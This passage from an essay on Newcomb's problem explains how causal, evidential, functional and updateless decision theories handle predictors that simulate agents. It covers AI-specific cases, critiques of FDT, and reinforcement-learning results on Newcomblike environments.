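This also means that the first premise is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose you think there is only a 0.2% chance that the predictor runs a copy. Your credence in being the copy is then 0.1% by the first way of reasoning and nearly 0.2% by the second. Either is enough to make one-boxing the better choice, if only barely. So someone who rejects the argument because the predictor might use a questionnaire has to be more than 99.8% sure that it does.

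The threshold is this low because one prize is a thousand times the other. If the opaque box held at most $10,000, you would need a credence above 1/11 that you are the copy. The more cautious reasoning would require an 18% chance that the predictor runs copies.

Adding copies doesn't simply strengthen the case. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers a predictor that runs three copies and goes by the majority. You are then the original with probability 1/4. If you are a copy, your choice matters only when the other two copies disagree. Suppose that every instance one-boxes with probability *r*. The other two then split with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), and the expected gain from one-boxing is

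3/4 × 2*r*(1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

If *r* is exactly 1, the other copies never split, so your vote changes nothing and you would rather have the extra $1,000. Neal finds that the best policy is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. He thinks even this small gain refutes the idea that you and your copies are a single person who must always choose alike.

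The same formula has another, worse solution. If you expect the other copies to two-box, your own vote is also wasted, so you will two-box too. A CDT agent facing this predictor could therefore settle into almost always one-boxing or into always two-boxing, depending on what it expects its copies to do.

### Counterfactual mugging

The argument has an even odder consequence in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You know these rules when the predictor tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

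Before the toss, you would have promised to pay, because the promise had an expected value of half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100, or $499,950. But once you know that the coin landed tails, you can't win the $1,000,000, and paying seems only to lose you $100. A CDT agent refuses to pay. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows how the coin landed and paying would give it no evidence of a better outcome.

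*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that the predictor goes to the trouble of making a prediction only if the coin lands heads. In that case the predictor runs a copy, tells it that the coin landed *tails*, and watches whether it pays. So after heads the one who hears the request is the copy, and after tails it is the original. With credence *p* in being the copy, paying is worth

*p* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *p*) × $100,

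which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/10,001. Since the coin is fair and one instance hears the request either way, one half seems the natural credence. Paying is then worth $499,950, exactly as much as the promise would have been.

The timing of the prediction doesn't change the case for paying. If the predictor ran the copy before tossing the coin, a copy would also hear the request when the coin later landed tails, and its answer would have no effect. If you divide your credence equally among the copy before heads, the copy before tails and the original, you would still expect to gain about $333,300 by paying.

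An agent has to doubt more in counterfactual mugging than in Newcomb's problem. In front of the two boxes, it can know everything about the world except which instance it is. In the mugging, it also has to doubt what it was told about the coin. If it watched the coin land tails, it has to doubt what it saw, because the copy must see the same thing.

### Whether the copy could find out

In both cases the predictor has to deceive the copy. It tells the copy that the coin landed tails when it landed heads, or that it has already filled the boxes when it hasn't. A CDT agent that was certain the predictor never deceives anyone, including copies, could conclude that it was the original, and would go back to two-boxing and refusing to pay the mugger.

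The predictor could assure you that you are the original, but this is no evidence if the copy hears the same assurance. If the predictor assures only you, then you and the copy have heard different things, and the copy's choice may not be a good guide to yours. A predictor that wants an accurate forecast therefore has good reason to tell you both the same thing.

The simulation also has to include more than your brain. Neal points out that your choice could depend on whether your pencil lead breaks during a calculation, so the predictor would have to simulate the room and seal it off from the outside world. Even then, he guesses that a simulation could in principle create a conscious being very similar to the person, but that for some people the copy would quite often choose differently.

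Some errors don't weaken the argument. In the 2006 paper, Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box after a near-perfect simulation. You have no reason to think this mistake is more likely in your case than in anyone else's. But if the simulation tends to go wrong when people think of a particular argument, and you have just thought of it, you have some reason to think the prediction about you is unreliable.

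### Prediction without a copy

The 2026 paper describes a predictor that needs no copies or future technology. The participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ mostly in religion, diet and the books they have read. The predictor has some of this information, perhaps from church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and gets 80% of its forecasts right. You don't know which records it uses or how they relate to people's choices.

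An EDT agent takes one box here, since 80% is well above 50.05%. Neal says you should take both. Something in your background has influenced both your choice and the predictor's data, but if you knew what it was, you would see that leaving the $1,000 behind couldn't help. He thinks this is true of every possible explanation, so it remains true when you don't know which is correct. Committed one-boxers would dispute that step. Either way, the possibility of being a copy gives you no reason to one-box in this town, because the predictor uses library records, which don't deliberate as a copy of you would.

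So Neal recommends two-boxing against the crude predictor and one-boxing against the simulator, and he thinks CDT gives both answers. He expects accuracy of 99.99% to require simulation. In 2006 he argued that anyone who proposes a very accurate predictor that uses neither simulation nor backward causation should at least hint at how it works. That demand is reasonable for people who struggle with the decision, but accuracy also depends on who is choosing. A reader of Aaronson's post noted that if the argument became famous and everyone accepted it, the predictor would only need to check whether you had heard of it. It would then fill the box for nearly everyone without simulating them, so you might as well take both boxes.

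Aaronson took this up in a later discussion below his *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*. If everyone became a one-boxer, predictors would get lazy and always put the million in the box. People would notice and start taking both boxes, and the predictors would have to be careful again. He expects the share of two-boxers to settle somewhere between zero and one, depending on how noisy the predictor's information is.

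A predictor might also be perfectly accurate without running a program, by proving what the program will do, as FairBot does with its opponents. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps still think it might be the prediction. On this view, if something is certain to act exactly as you do, you should treat it as a copy of you, whatever is going on inside it. This would answer the objection that not every predictor simulates the agent. But it is much harder to believe that you might be part of a proof than a running copy of yourself.

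In many problems, including some where nobody literally runs a copy of the agent, they can also assign the agent beliefs about which instance it is so that CDT permits whatever policy would have been best to adopt at the outset. This method can fail when another party's behaviour changes abruptly in response to a tiny change in the agent's own probabilities. They conclude that for some problems of this kind, no reasonable beliefs about which instance one is will always make CDT permit the best initial policy.

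### What the copy wants

The third premise is that the copy cares about the original's winnings. The copy will never spend the money, and the predictor will probably switch it off within minutes. If the copy cares only about what happens to itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it values. You should then decide as if you were the original, as Neal accepts, and CDT again implies that you should take both boxes.

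When a reader asked what the copy would find on opening the box, Aaronson said that it didn't matter. In his view, knowing that you may be the copy should affect what you do, but your aim is still to make the original rich, even if the copy vanishes as soon as it has chosen. He admitted that the threat to Dr. Evil works only on the opposite assumption, that the duplicate fears for itself. He thought that accepting both arguments would require an essential difference between the cases. He suggested that the difference is that Newcomb's problem specifies no reward for the copy, so the original's winnings are the only known stake.

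In 2006 Neal supposed that the copy has sympathy for the original, or that you had planned to give the money to charity anyway. The charity version seems safe, because a hospital benefits equally whether you or the copy was responsible for the donation. Twenty years later he went further and doubted that a copy could coherently be indifferent to the original. He says that who you are changes from minute to minute, so if you cared only about the exact person you are now, you wouldn't care about your own future either.

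A selfish copy can answer that its future self would remember its present thoughts and carry out its plans. The original won't, because their lives separated when the predictor scanned the original, and nothing the copy thinks or feels will ever reach it. It doesn't seem incoherent to care about whoever will continue your life but not about someone who only shares your past.

However, the copy doesn't need to care very much about the original. If it values each dollar the original gets at a fraction *w* of a dollar of its own, then at even odds of being the copy, one-boxing is better whenever *w* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means *w* only has to exceed one thousandth. Most people would presumably care at least that much about someone with their own name, family and memories. A strictly selfish agent would still two-box, because it would place no value on the original's money.

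### A copy with other goals

The predictor can also deliberately undermine the third premise. Suppose you want money for a children's hospital, and the predictor simulates an agent that makes decisions exactly as you do but wants money for an animal shelter. It offers this agent a million for the shelter in the opaque box, and fills your opaque box only if the agent takes only that box. If you know the predictor works this way, you can tell that you aren't the simulated agent because you want money for the hospital, so as a follower of CDT you take both boxes.

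If the simulated agent also knows how the predictor works, it can tell from its love of animals that it is in the simulation. Nothing it does will benefit a shelter, and it doesn't care about your hospital. The predictor can still be very accurate, because both agents run the same procedure and both can find out which one they are. An agent following FDT would still one-box, because it would recognize that both agents run its procedure.

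You can resist this only as long as you don't know how the predictor works. If all you have seen is a long run of correct forecasts, the predictor might be running an exact copy of you, with the same goals, and even a small chance of that is enough for the argument to work. Once someone tells you that the copy's goals were altered, you no longer have the uncertainty that the argument depends on.

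### A copy without experience

Neal's argument assumes functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is how its states work together, not what it is made of. On that view, a detailed enough simulation of you has experiences like yours, so being conscious doesn't show that you are the original. Neal also considers the possibility that the copy would be a "zombie", behaving just like you but feeling nothing. Because you are conscious, you would then know that you weren't the copy, and he thinks you should treat the predictor like one that uses church lists and library records, and take both boxes.

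But the zombie would go through the same steps. It would also say that it was conscious and therefore the original, and it would take both boxes, so the predictor would leave your opaque box empty. A two-boxer will reply that the zombie is wrong about being conscious and you are right, and that with an empty box in front of you, you are still better off taking the $1,000. This is the ordinary dispute about Newcomb's problem, and if copies have no experience, the argument that you may be the copy can't settle it.

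### When the agent is a program

Neal treats an AI participant as a separate problem and doesn't assume that an AI should decide as a human should. A predictor could run a duplicate of the AI in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and have a perfect forecast before the original began to deliberate.

If the first premise means that prediction requires simulation, it is false of programs as well as people. A predictor might instead rely on an AI's published test results. But if a predictor has the AI's files and $1,000,000 is at stake, it would be strange not to spend a few dollars on running a copy. So an AI that knows its weights are public has far better grounds than any human for thinking the chance that the predictor ran a copy is above 0.2%. If the AI chooses partly at random, a single run can give the wrong forecast, but as with the careless assistant's error, the AI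 can't foresee the mistake and so can't exploit it.

The predictor can also match the copy's situation to the original's much more easily if the AI receives only text, because it doesn't have to replicate a room or physical objects such as a pencil.

To the extent that developers can control an AI's goals, they largely determine what the copy cares about. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that its assumption about the copy's motives may be a weak point, but adds that you would want to build such an agent to care about its real-world counterpart. A careless developer could easily get this wrong, for example by building an AI to maximise the balance shown on its own screen. That AI would value a simulated million as much as a real one, and would have no reason to give up anything for the original.

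Neal asks whether two computers running the same AI on the same inputs would contain two conscious beings or only one, and leaves the question open. But the AI may not need an answer to do the calculation. It only has to estimate how likely its output is to go to the predictor and how likely that output is to decide which real boxes someone opens, and it could do that whether or not it feels anything.

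Neal briefly mentions and sets aside another possibility, that there is no original and no money, and someone is just running the program to see what it does. This is easy to arrange with an AI. The AI's choice in such a run wouldn't affect anyone's winnings, so the possibility doesn't change which choice is better. An AI that was 99% sure of being in such a run, and divided the remaining 1% evenly between being the original and being the predictor's copy, would still expect to gain $4,995 by taking one box instead of both.

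## Decision theories designed for agents that can be simulated

A CDT agent that thinks it may be the predictor's copy will take one box, provided the copy cares what the original wins. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a case in which being unsure whether you are the copy doesn't help. You are a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away, and gives you both the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Whichever of the two you are, your choice can't affect what the other sends, and taking the $1,000 leaves you $1,000 richer. So a CDT agent takes the $1,000 and its copy does the same, though each would have received $1,000,000 if both had sent it.

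Carlsmith thinks this is crazy, because two identical programs with the same inputs can't choose differently. If you write a sentence on your whiteboard, the same sentence appears on your copy's whiteboard, even if your copy is light-years away. A small group of researchers developed decision theories for agents in this position. Several of the researchers were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI risk.

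### Why designers took up the problem

Philosophers usually ask what it is rational to do in a given situation. The designer of an AI also has to choose how the agent will make decisions in general, knowing that other people may get hold of its code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that a designer who can't define the best decision even in theory probably isn't ready to build practical shortcuts for finding it.

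Their examples involve a wealthy AI that trades stocks. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets her predict it perfectly. She also writes a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the AI pays $100 million within a day. She is cautious, so she will release it only if she is sure that the AI will pay. After the release, a CDT agent pays because it would lose more by refusing. She foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI were certain to refuse, she would never release it, and the AI would lose nothing.

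EDT agents are vulnerable to a different trick. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher, known for her honesty, finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money. An EDT agent pays because paying would be good news, meaning there was no scandal, even though paying can't prevent one. If the researcher does this every time, an agent that pays loses an average of $100.2 million (0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million), while one that refuses loses an average of $0.6 million.

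### Agents that rewrite themselves

A capable AI might notice such weaknesses and fix them. Yudkowsky (2010) points out in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a CDT agent would commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor examined it, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. Soares and Fallenstein give another example in which CDT recommends that an agent stop using CDT. The agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, and each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Both will defect unless the agent first rewrites itself to cooperate, in which case the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2.

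But CDT recommends this only if the rewrite comes before the copying. Afterwards, each copy treats the other's decision as independent of its own and sees no reason to change. Suppose the manufacturer copied the AI negotiator's files on Monday, and on Tuesday the negotiator can make itself immune to threats. It can't change Monday's files, so by CDT's reasoning the immunity wouldn't prevent a threat and would only lose it a deal if a threat came, so it declines. If the engineers' copy gets the same chance during a rehearsal, it will reason the same way and decline too. If the negotiator were disposed to accept the immunity, the copy would also accept it, and the engineers would learn that threats don't work.

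Soares and Fallenstein call their version "retro blackmail". The researcher with the virus has the trading AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent that is sure her simulated instance won't make the change would pay up to $49 million to avoid making it, because it expects her to release the virus either way and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Commenters on Carlsmith's essay use the name "Son-of-CDT" for the agent a CDT agent would turn itself into, which one-boxes if the prediction comes after the rewrite and two-boxes if it came before. A developer whose model has leaked therefore can't count on a CDT agent to repair itself. The agent might still avoid the blackmail if it thought it could be the researcher's simulated instance and cared about the original's money, but the newer theories are meant to work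 without either condition.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

Nozick asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from the medical cases in which nearly everyone agrees with CDT. In Yudkowsky's version of a medical case, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives slight protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. An EDT agent that doesn't know whether it has the gene avoids gum because chewing would be evidence that it does, even though avoiding gum only raises its risk of dying.

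Yudkowsky answers Nozick by asking what a CDT agent would commit to in advance. It would bind itself to one-boxing, because the predictor responds to how it will decide, but it would have no reason to bind itself to avoiding gum, because no resolution can affect its genes. His timeless decision theory represents this difference by adding points to causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. The added points stand for the results of abstract computations, and the agent treats its decision as one of those results. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both depend on the same sum. Likewise, an agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it both depend on the same computation.

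Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which he proposed in 2009, also changes what the agent chooses. The agent picks a policy, meaning a plan that assigns an act to everything it might observe, based on which would have been best before it observed anything. Even once the virus is out, a UDT agent refuses, because refusing is the better policy overall. In counterfactual mugging, it hands over the $100, because paying was the better policy before the toss. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the real virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. This is close to the argument that you may be the copy, except that the agent needn't believe it could be a copy.

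Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents FDT as a single rule that covers all these cases. Abram Demski, who works on related theories, describes FDT as an umbrella term that is vague partly by design. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends it in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal.

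### One variable for the agent and its copy

Suppose you follow FDT and face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Let *F* be the output of your decision procedure, given everything you now believe.

1. You draw up a model of the situation that includes *F*. What you take depends on *F*. The prediction depends on *F* as well, because the predictor either ran your procedure or worked out what its output would be. The contents of the opaque box depend on the prediction.
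2. You suppose that *F* is "one box" and change whatever depends on *F* to match. You take one box, and the predictor has filled it with probability 99%. This is worth $990,000.
3. You suppose instead that *F* is "both boxes". You take both, and the opaque box is full with probability 1%. This is worth $11,000.
4. The first figure is higher, so you take one box.

A CDT agent, by contrast, imagines changing only its physical act and holds the prediction fixed. An FDT agent thinks it makes no sense to imagine its decision procedure giving one answer when it runs the procedure itself and another in the predictor's copy, so it imagines the prediction changing too. It can reason this way without believing that anything travels back in time.

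The two dollar figures are the same as for EDT. EDT counts every correlation between the act and the rest of the world, while FDT counts only those that run through *F*. The gene for throat abscesses doesn't depend on *F*, so an FDT agent chews the gum. Whether there is a scandal doesn't depend on *F* either, so the agent ignores the researcher's message.

| Situation | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
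| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Perfect copy, each can send $1,000,000 | Take $1,000 | Send | Send |
| Gum and the gene | Chew | Don't chew | Chew |
| Message about the scandal | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Virus already released | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Newcomb's problem with the million in view | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

In the last row, both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent that sees the million still takes only that box, because *F* now stands for what its procedure does *on seeing a full box*, and the predictor had to work this out before filling it. If *F* were "both boxes", the agent would probably be looking at an empty box.

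Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she thinks you will pay her $1,000 once you get there. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy, but she can't make you pay. CDT and EDT agents know in the desert that they will see nothing to gain by paying once they reach the city, so the driver would see through their promise and leave them behind. Many people think it is rational to pay the driver and also to take both transparent boxes. But if dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the two problems have the same structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions that depend this much on how a problem is described aren't much of a guide.

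### When the agent can run the predictor

A powerful AI might be able to predict its predictor, which leads to a problem known as "agent simulates predictor". Suppose the predictor has your code but only a modest computer, while you have enough computing power to run the predictor's program. Before choosing, you run it and learn what the predictor put in the opaque box. Whatever you find, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. The predictor can't run you, but it can work out that an agent that already knows the prediction will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor might have won the million.

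Such a decision theory is easiest to analyse for an agent that decides by searching for proofs. FDT needs a diagram of what depends on *F*, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no known general method for deriving one from observation. A proof-based version of UDT doesn't need the diagram. The agent has a description of its own program and its surroundings, and goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it looks for a proof that some act would lead to it, and it performs the first act for which it finds a proof. In Newcomb's problem, it first looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act yields $1,000,000, and so on.

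How well this works depends on which axioms each side uses. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false. Suppose the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches in ZFC, up to some very large length. The agent can prove that the predictor will be right about it, so it finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box. The predictor finds a proof that the agent will one-box and fills the box.

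In the reverse case, the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length, while the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without limit. Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can retrace it step by step and prove what is in the box.

- If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
- If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes both.

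The predictor can quickly prove that the agent will take both boxes whatever the opaque box contains, so it leaves that box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. The agent goes wrong because, once it has proved what is in the box, it treats the contents as independent of its choice, as a CDT agent would. Even so, two-boxing is arguably reasonable here, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable.

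In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov describes the problem as an agent thinking too much and so losing control over some of its instances. It might do better if it settled on one-boxing before working out the prediction. But then it needs a rule for when to stop thinking, and in most situations more information helps.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which the stronger predictor also does worse. A human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave both with nothing.

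Another difficulty is that anything follows from a contradiction. If a program always outputs "low", one can prove that it never outputs "medium", and therefore also that *if* it output "medium", it would get the highest payoff available. A proof-based search for this program's best option might then settle on "medium" for no good reason. An agent running the search on itself avoids this, because if it proved that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, contradicting the proof. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that such proofs are the right way to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

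### Which computations count as the same

FDT has had few supporters among academic decision theorists outside the group that developed it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed an earlier version of the 2017 paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The philosopher William MacAskill published his own objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

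MacAskill asks what it means for a predictor to run your procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing in different notation if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different things if it means "negative". He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which is true. If so, nothing determines whether the predictor ran your procedure, or what FDT recommends.

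MacAskill also doubts that most predictors would run anything like your decision procedure. A predictor might simply know that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, and he thinks this undermines the theory, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. Neal, who defends CDT, makes the same distinction between a predictor that simulates you and one that relies on library records. MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp boundary between a crude statistical indicator and a sophisticated predictor. If one gradually turned the first into the second, a tiny change at some point would flip FDT's advice.

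Demski replies that other theories are vague in the same way once the agent is a physical program that can prove things about its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. If the engineers run the negotiator's exact weights on the same text, very few people would deny that the copy runs the same procedure. This is harder to judge if they compress the weights or use an earlier version of the model with different training. FDT has no agreed way to decide how much such a copy's behaviour depends on the negotiator's.

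Schwarz objects to the kind of supposition that FDT requires. If your procedure in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On that understanding, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. People can also think sensibly about how their choices bear on what others predict. These examples show that useful rules of thumb exist, but a designer would want an exact rule, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't have. CDT has a similar problem with deterministic programs. As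 a commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out, if the twin AIs are going to take the $1,000, it is already impossible for them both to send the million. Any theory that compares a program's options has to consider acts the program will not perform.

### When the prediction is already known

MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation is most clearly wrong when you already know what was predicted. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you, planning to put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying that she did predict this. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

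You can see that the left box has a bomb that will kill you and that taking the right box costs $100. According to MacAskill, FDT still recommends the left box, because if your decision procedure chose left, the simulation would have chosen left too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks any acceptable theory should obey a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says to choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring, and here that is the right box.

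Demski answers that we should judge the policy by the probabilities that define the problem. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100 for certain. Taking the left box is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to you, and people accept much larger risks to save $100. He thinks someone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and in this problem nearly everyone who would take the left box never sees a bomb there. MacAskill finds it unconvincing to judge someone's choice by how they would have fared in situations they aren't in.

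Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that what the simulation saw matters. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. So if you see a bomb there, the predictor must have made a mistake, and UDT agrees that you should take the right box. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person would take the right box, reasoning that the simulation will end whatever it does, while the real person will burn if they take the left box. UDT can't express this selfishness, because it values whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thinks this could be a defect in a theory for humans, but sees no reason to build an AI with such selfish values.

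Schwarz raises the same problem with much lower stakes. Someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you, and you can stop them for good by paying $1. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly, so an FDT agent may occasionally be blackmailed, and it will refuse to pay. Schwarz calls that insane, because "not being blackmailed" is no longer one of the options. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

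He also gives an example in which FDT seems to make its followers worse off. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent in your place would not have children and would be happier.

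Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, doesn't think it is a decisive objection to a theory that it sometimes recommends an option you can see has a lower payoff. He worries instead that if you should choose the policy you would once have committed to, it is very unclear how much of your present knowledge to set aside. In Demski's calculation, the problem description specifies the starting point, but an AI in the real world has no such description.

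### Rewarded dispositions and rational acts

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results, arguing that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Both men would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and would find it strange if the correct theory of rationality were one parents should keep from their children.

MacAskill replies that they are confusing the question of whether a particular act is right, which CDT and EDT are meant to answer, with the question of what kind of agent it is best to be. The answers can differ, just as a utilitarian might do more good by following simple rules than by calculating the consequences of every act. He suggests applying CDT to both questions. It might then be best to be someone who cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act once you are in one. Two-boxers make a similar point about precommitment.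 Carlsmith, putting their case, notes that if a powerful AI paid millions to people who believed that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring that belief even though it would still be false.

In response to such examples, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would be unfair to reward people for *how* they decide, as a predictor would if it paid only those who decide by picking the alphabetically first option. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a theory whose followers should, by its own standards, abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rationality. MacAskill objects that they never define which problems are fair, and that CDT's defenders will say that two-boxing maximises expected utility.

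This dispute matters less to a designer, who can choose an agent's disposition whether or not philosophers call the resulting acts rational. The critics still object that FDT may not be the best disposition to build in. Schwarz would build a CDT agent and change what it wants. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two clones each get 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose each clone cares as much about the other's sentence as her own, and so wants to minimize the total. If the other stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT recommends it. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

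Such an agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says that such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. That is plausible for humans, but less so for an AI whose files many other people can run. A developer would also have to get the new preferences right, since an AI trader proud enough to lose $150 million rather than pay $100 million might refuse a reasonable settlement in a dispute that involved no prediction. MacAskill expects that the best procedure to code into an AI would be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and would depend on the AI's surroundings and available computing power.

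### What learning agents do

Developers mostly train AI systems rather than programming a decision theory into them. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what one common kind of training produces when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. They believe this often happens when AI systems deal with people or with each other. For example, if drivers learn that a kind of self-driving car is always cautious, they may start cutting it off. Caution then slows the car more than it would in an experiment where other drivers didn't know what to expect.

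In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things out and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it gets. The agents in the paper are value-based: they keep a running estimate of the reward each act brings, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* with which the agent one-boxes, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box holds 10 points if full, and the other box always holds 5. The average rewards are therefore

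- one-boxing: 10*p*
- two-boxing: 10*p* + 5.

Suppose the agent starts by one-boxing half the time. It gets an average of 5 points when it takes one box and 10 when it takes both, so it learns to take both more often. As *p*, its probability of one-boxing, falls, the predictor fills the box less often and both averages drop, but two-boxing stays 5 points ahead. The agent ends up always two-boxing and earns 5 points a round. A policy earns an average of 5 + 5*p* points a round, so an agent that always one-boxed would earn 10.

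Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such an agent keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every act it takes is the best available *given that the agent has that policy*. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. The result doesn't hold if the agent stops exploring. An agent that settles on one-boxing early and never tries two-boxing again may never discover the extra 5 points, so it can keep earning 10.

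Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities you will be in and goes there. The best policy is to choose each city with equal probability. One standard type of learner nearly always picks whichever act currently looks best, so it can't settle on an even split. Whenever it favours one city, Death goes there too, and the other city starts to look better. But in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, which is to play each move a third of the time.

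These theorems show that an agent can learn to behave like a follower of CDT without anyone intending it, because its training compares the rewards of different acts under its current policy. They don't settle how today's language models behave, because those models first learn to predict text, including a lot of text about Newcomb's problem, and much of their later training doesn't estimate a value for each act.

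In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. A model trained on arguments for one-boxing could repeat them in its answers and still take both boxes when the reward was real. To test for this, one could ask the model what it would do, run copies of it and fill the boxes according to their choices, and then let the original choose in a task where the points count. The copies would have to believe that their points counted too, or they might choose differently from the original.

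## When another player can simulate the AI

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor always makes a prediction and fills the boxes by the same rule. A real simulator has its own money at stake and may decide that running a copy of the AI isn't worth the cost. Whoever deploys the AI can anticipate that decision and instruct the AI accordingly. Kovařík and colleagues study what happens when both sides respond to each other in this way.

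The model takes any game in which two players each choose from a list of actions, and gives only one of them, the simulator, an extra option. She can pay a cost *c* to learn which action the other player, the AI, has chosen, and then make her best reply. The AI doesn't find out whether she simulated it. The simulation is perfectly accurate, so it reveals even the result of a coin toss that the AI is about to use to decide. Once she has simulated the AI, she always does what is best for her, so she can't threaten to punish it at her own expense.

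### The trust game

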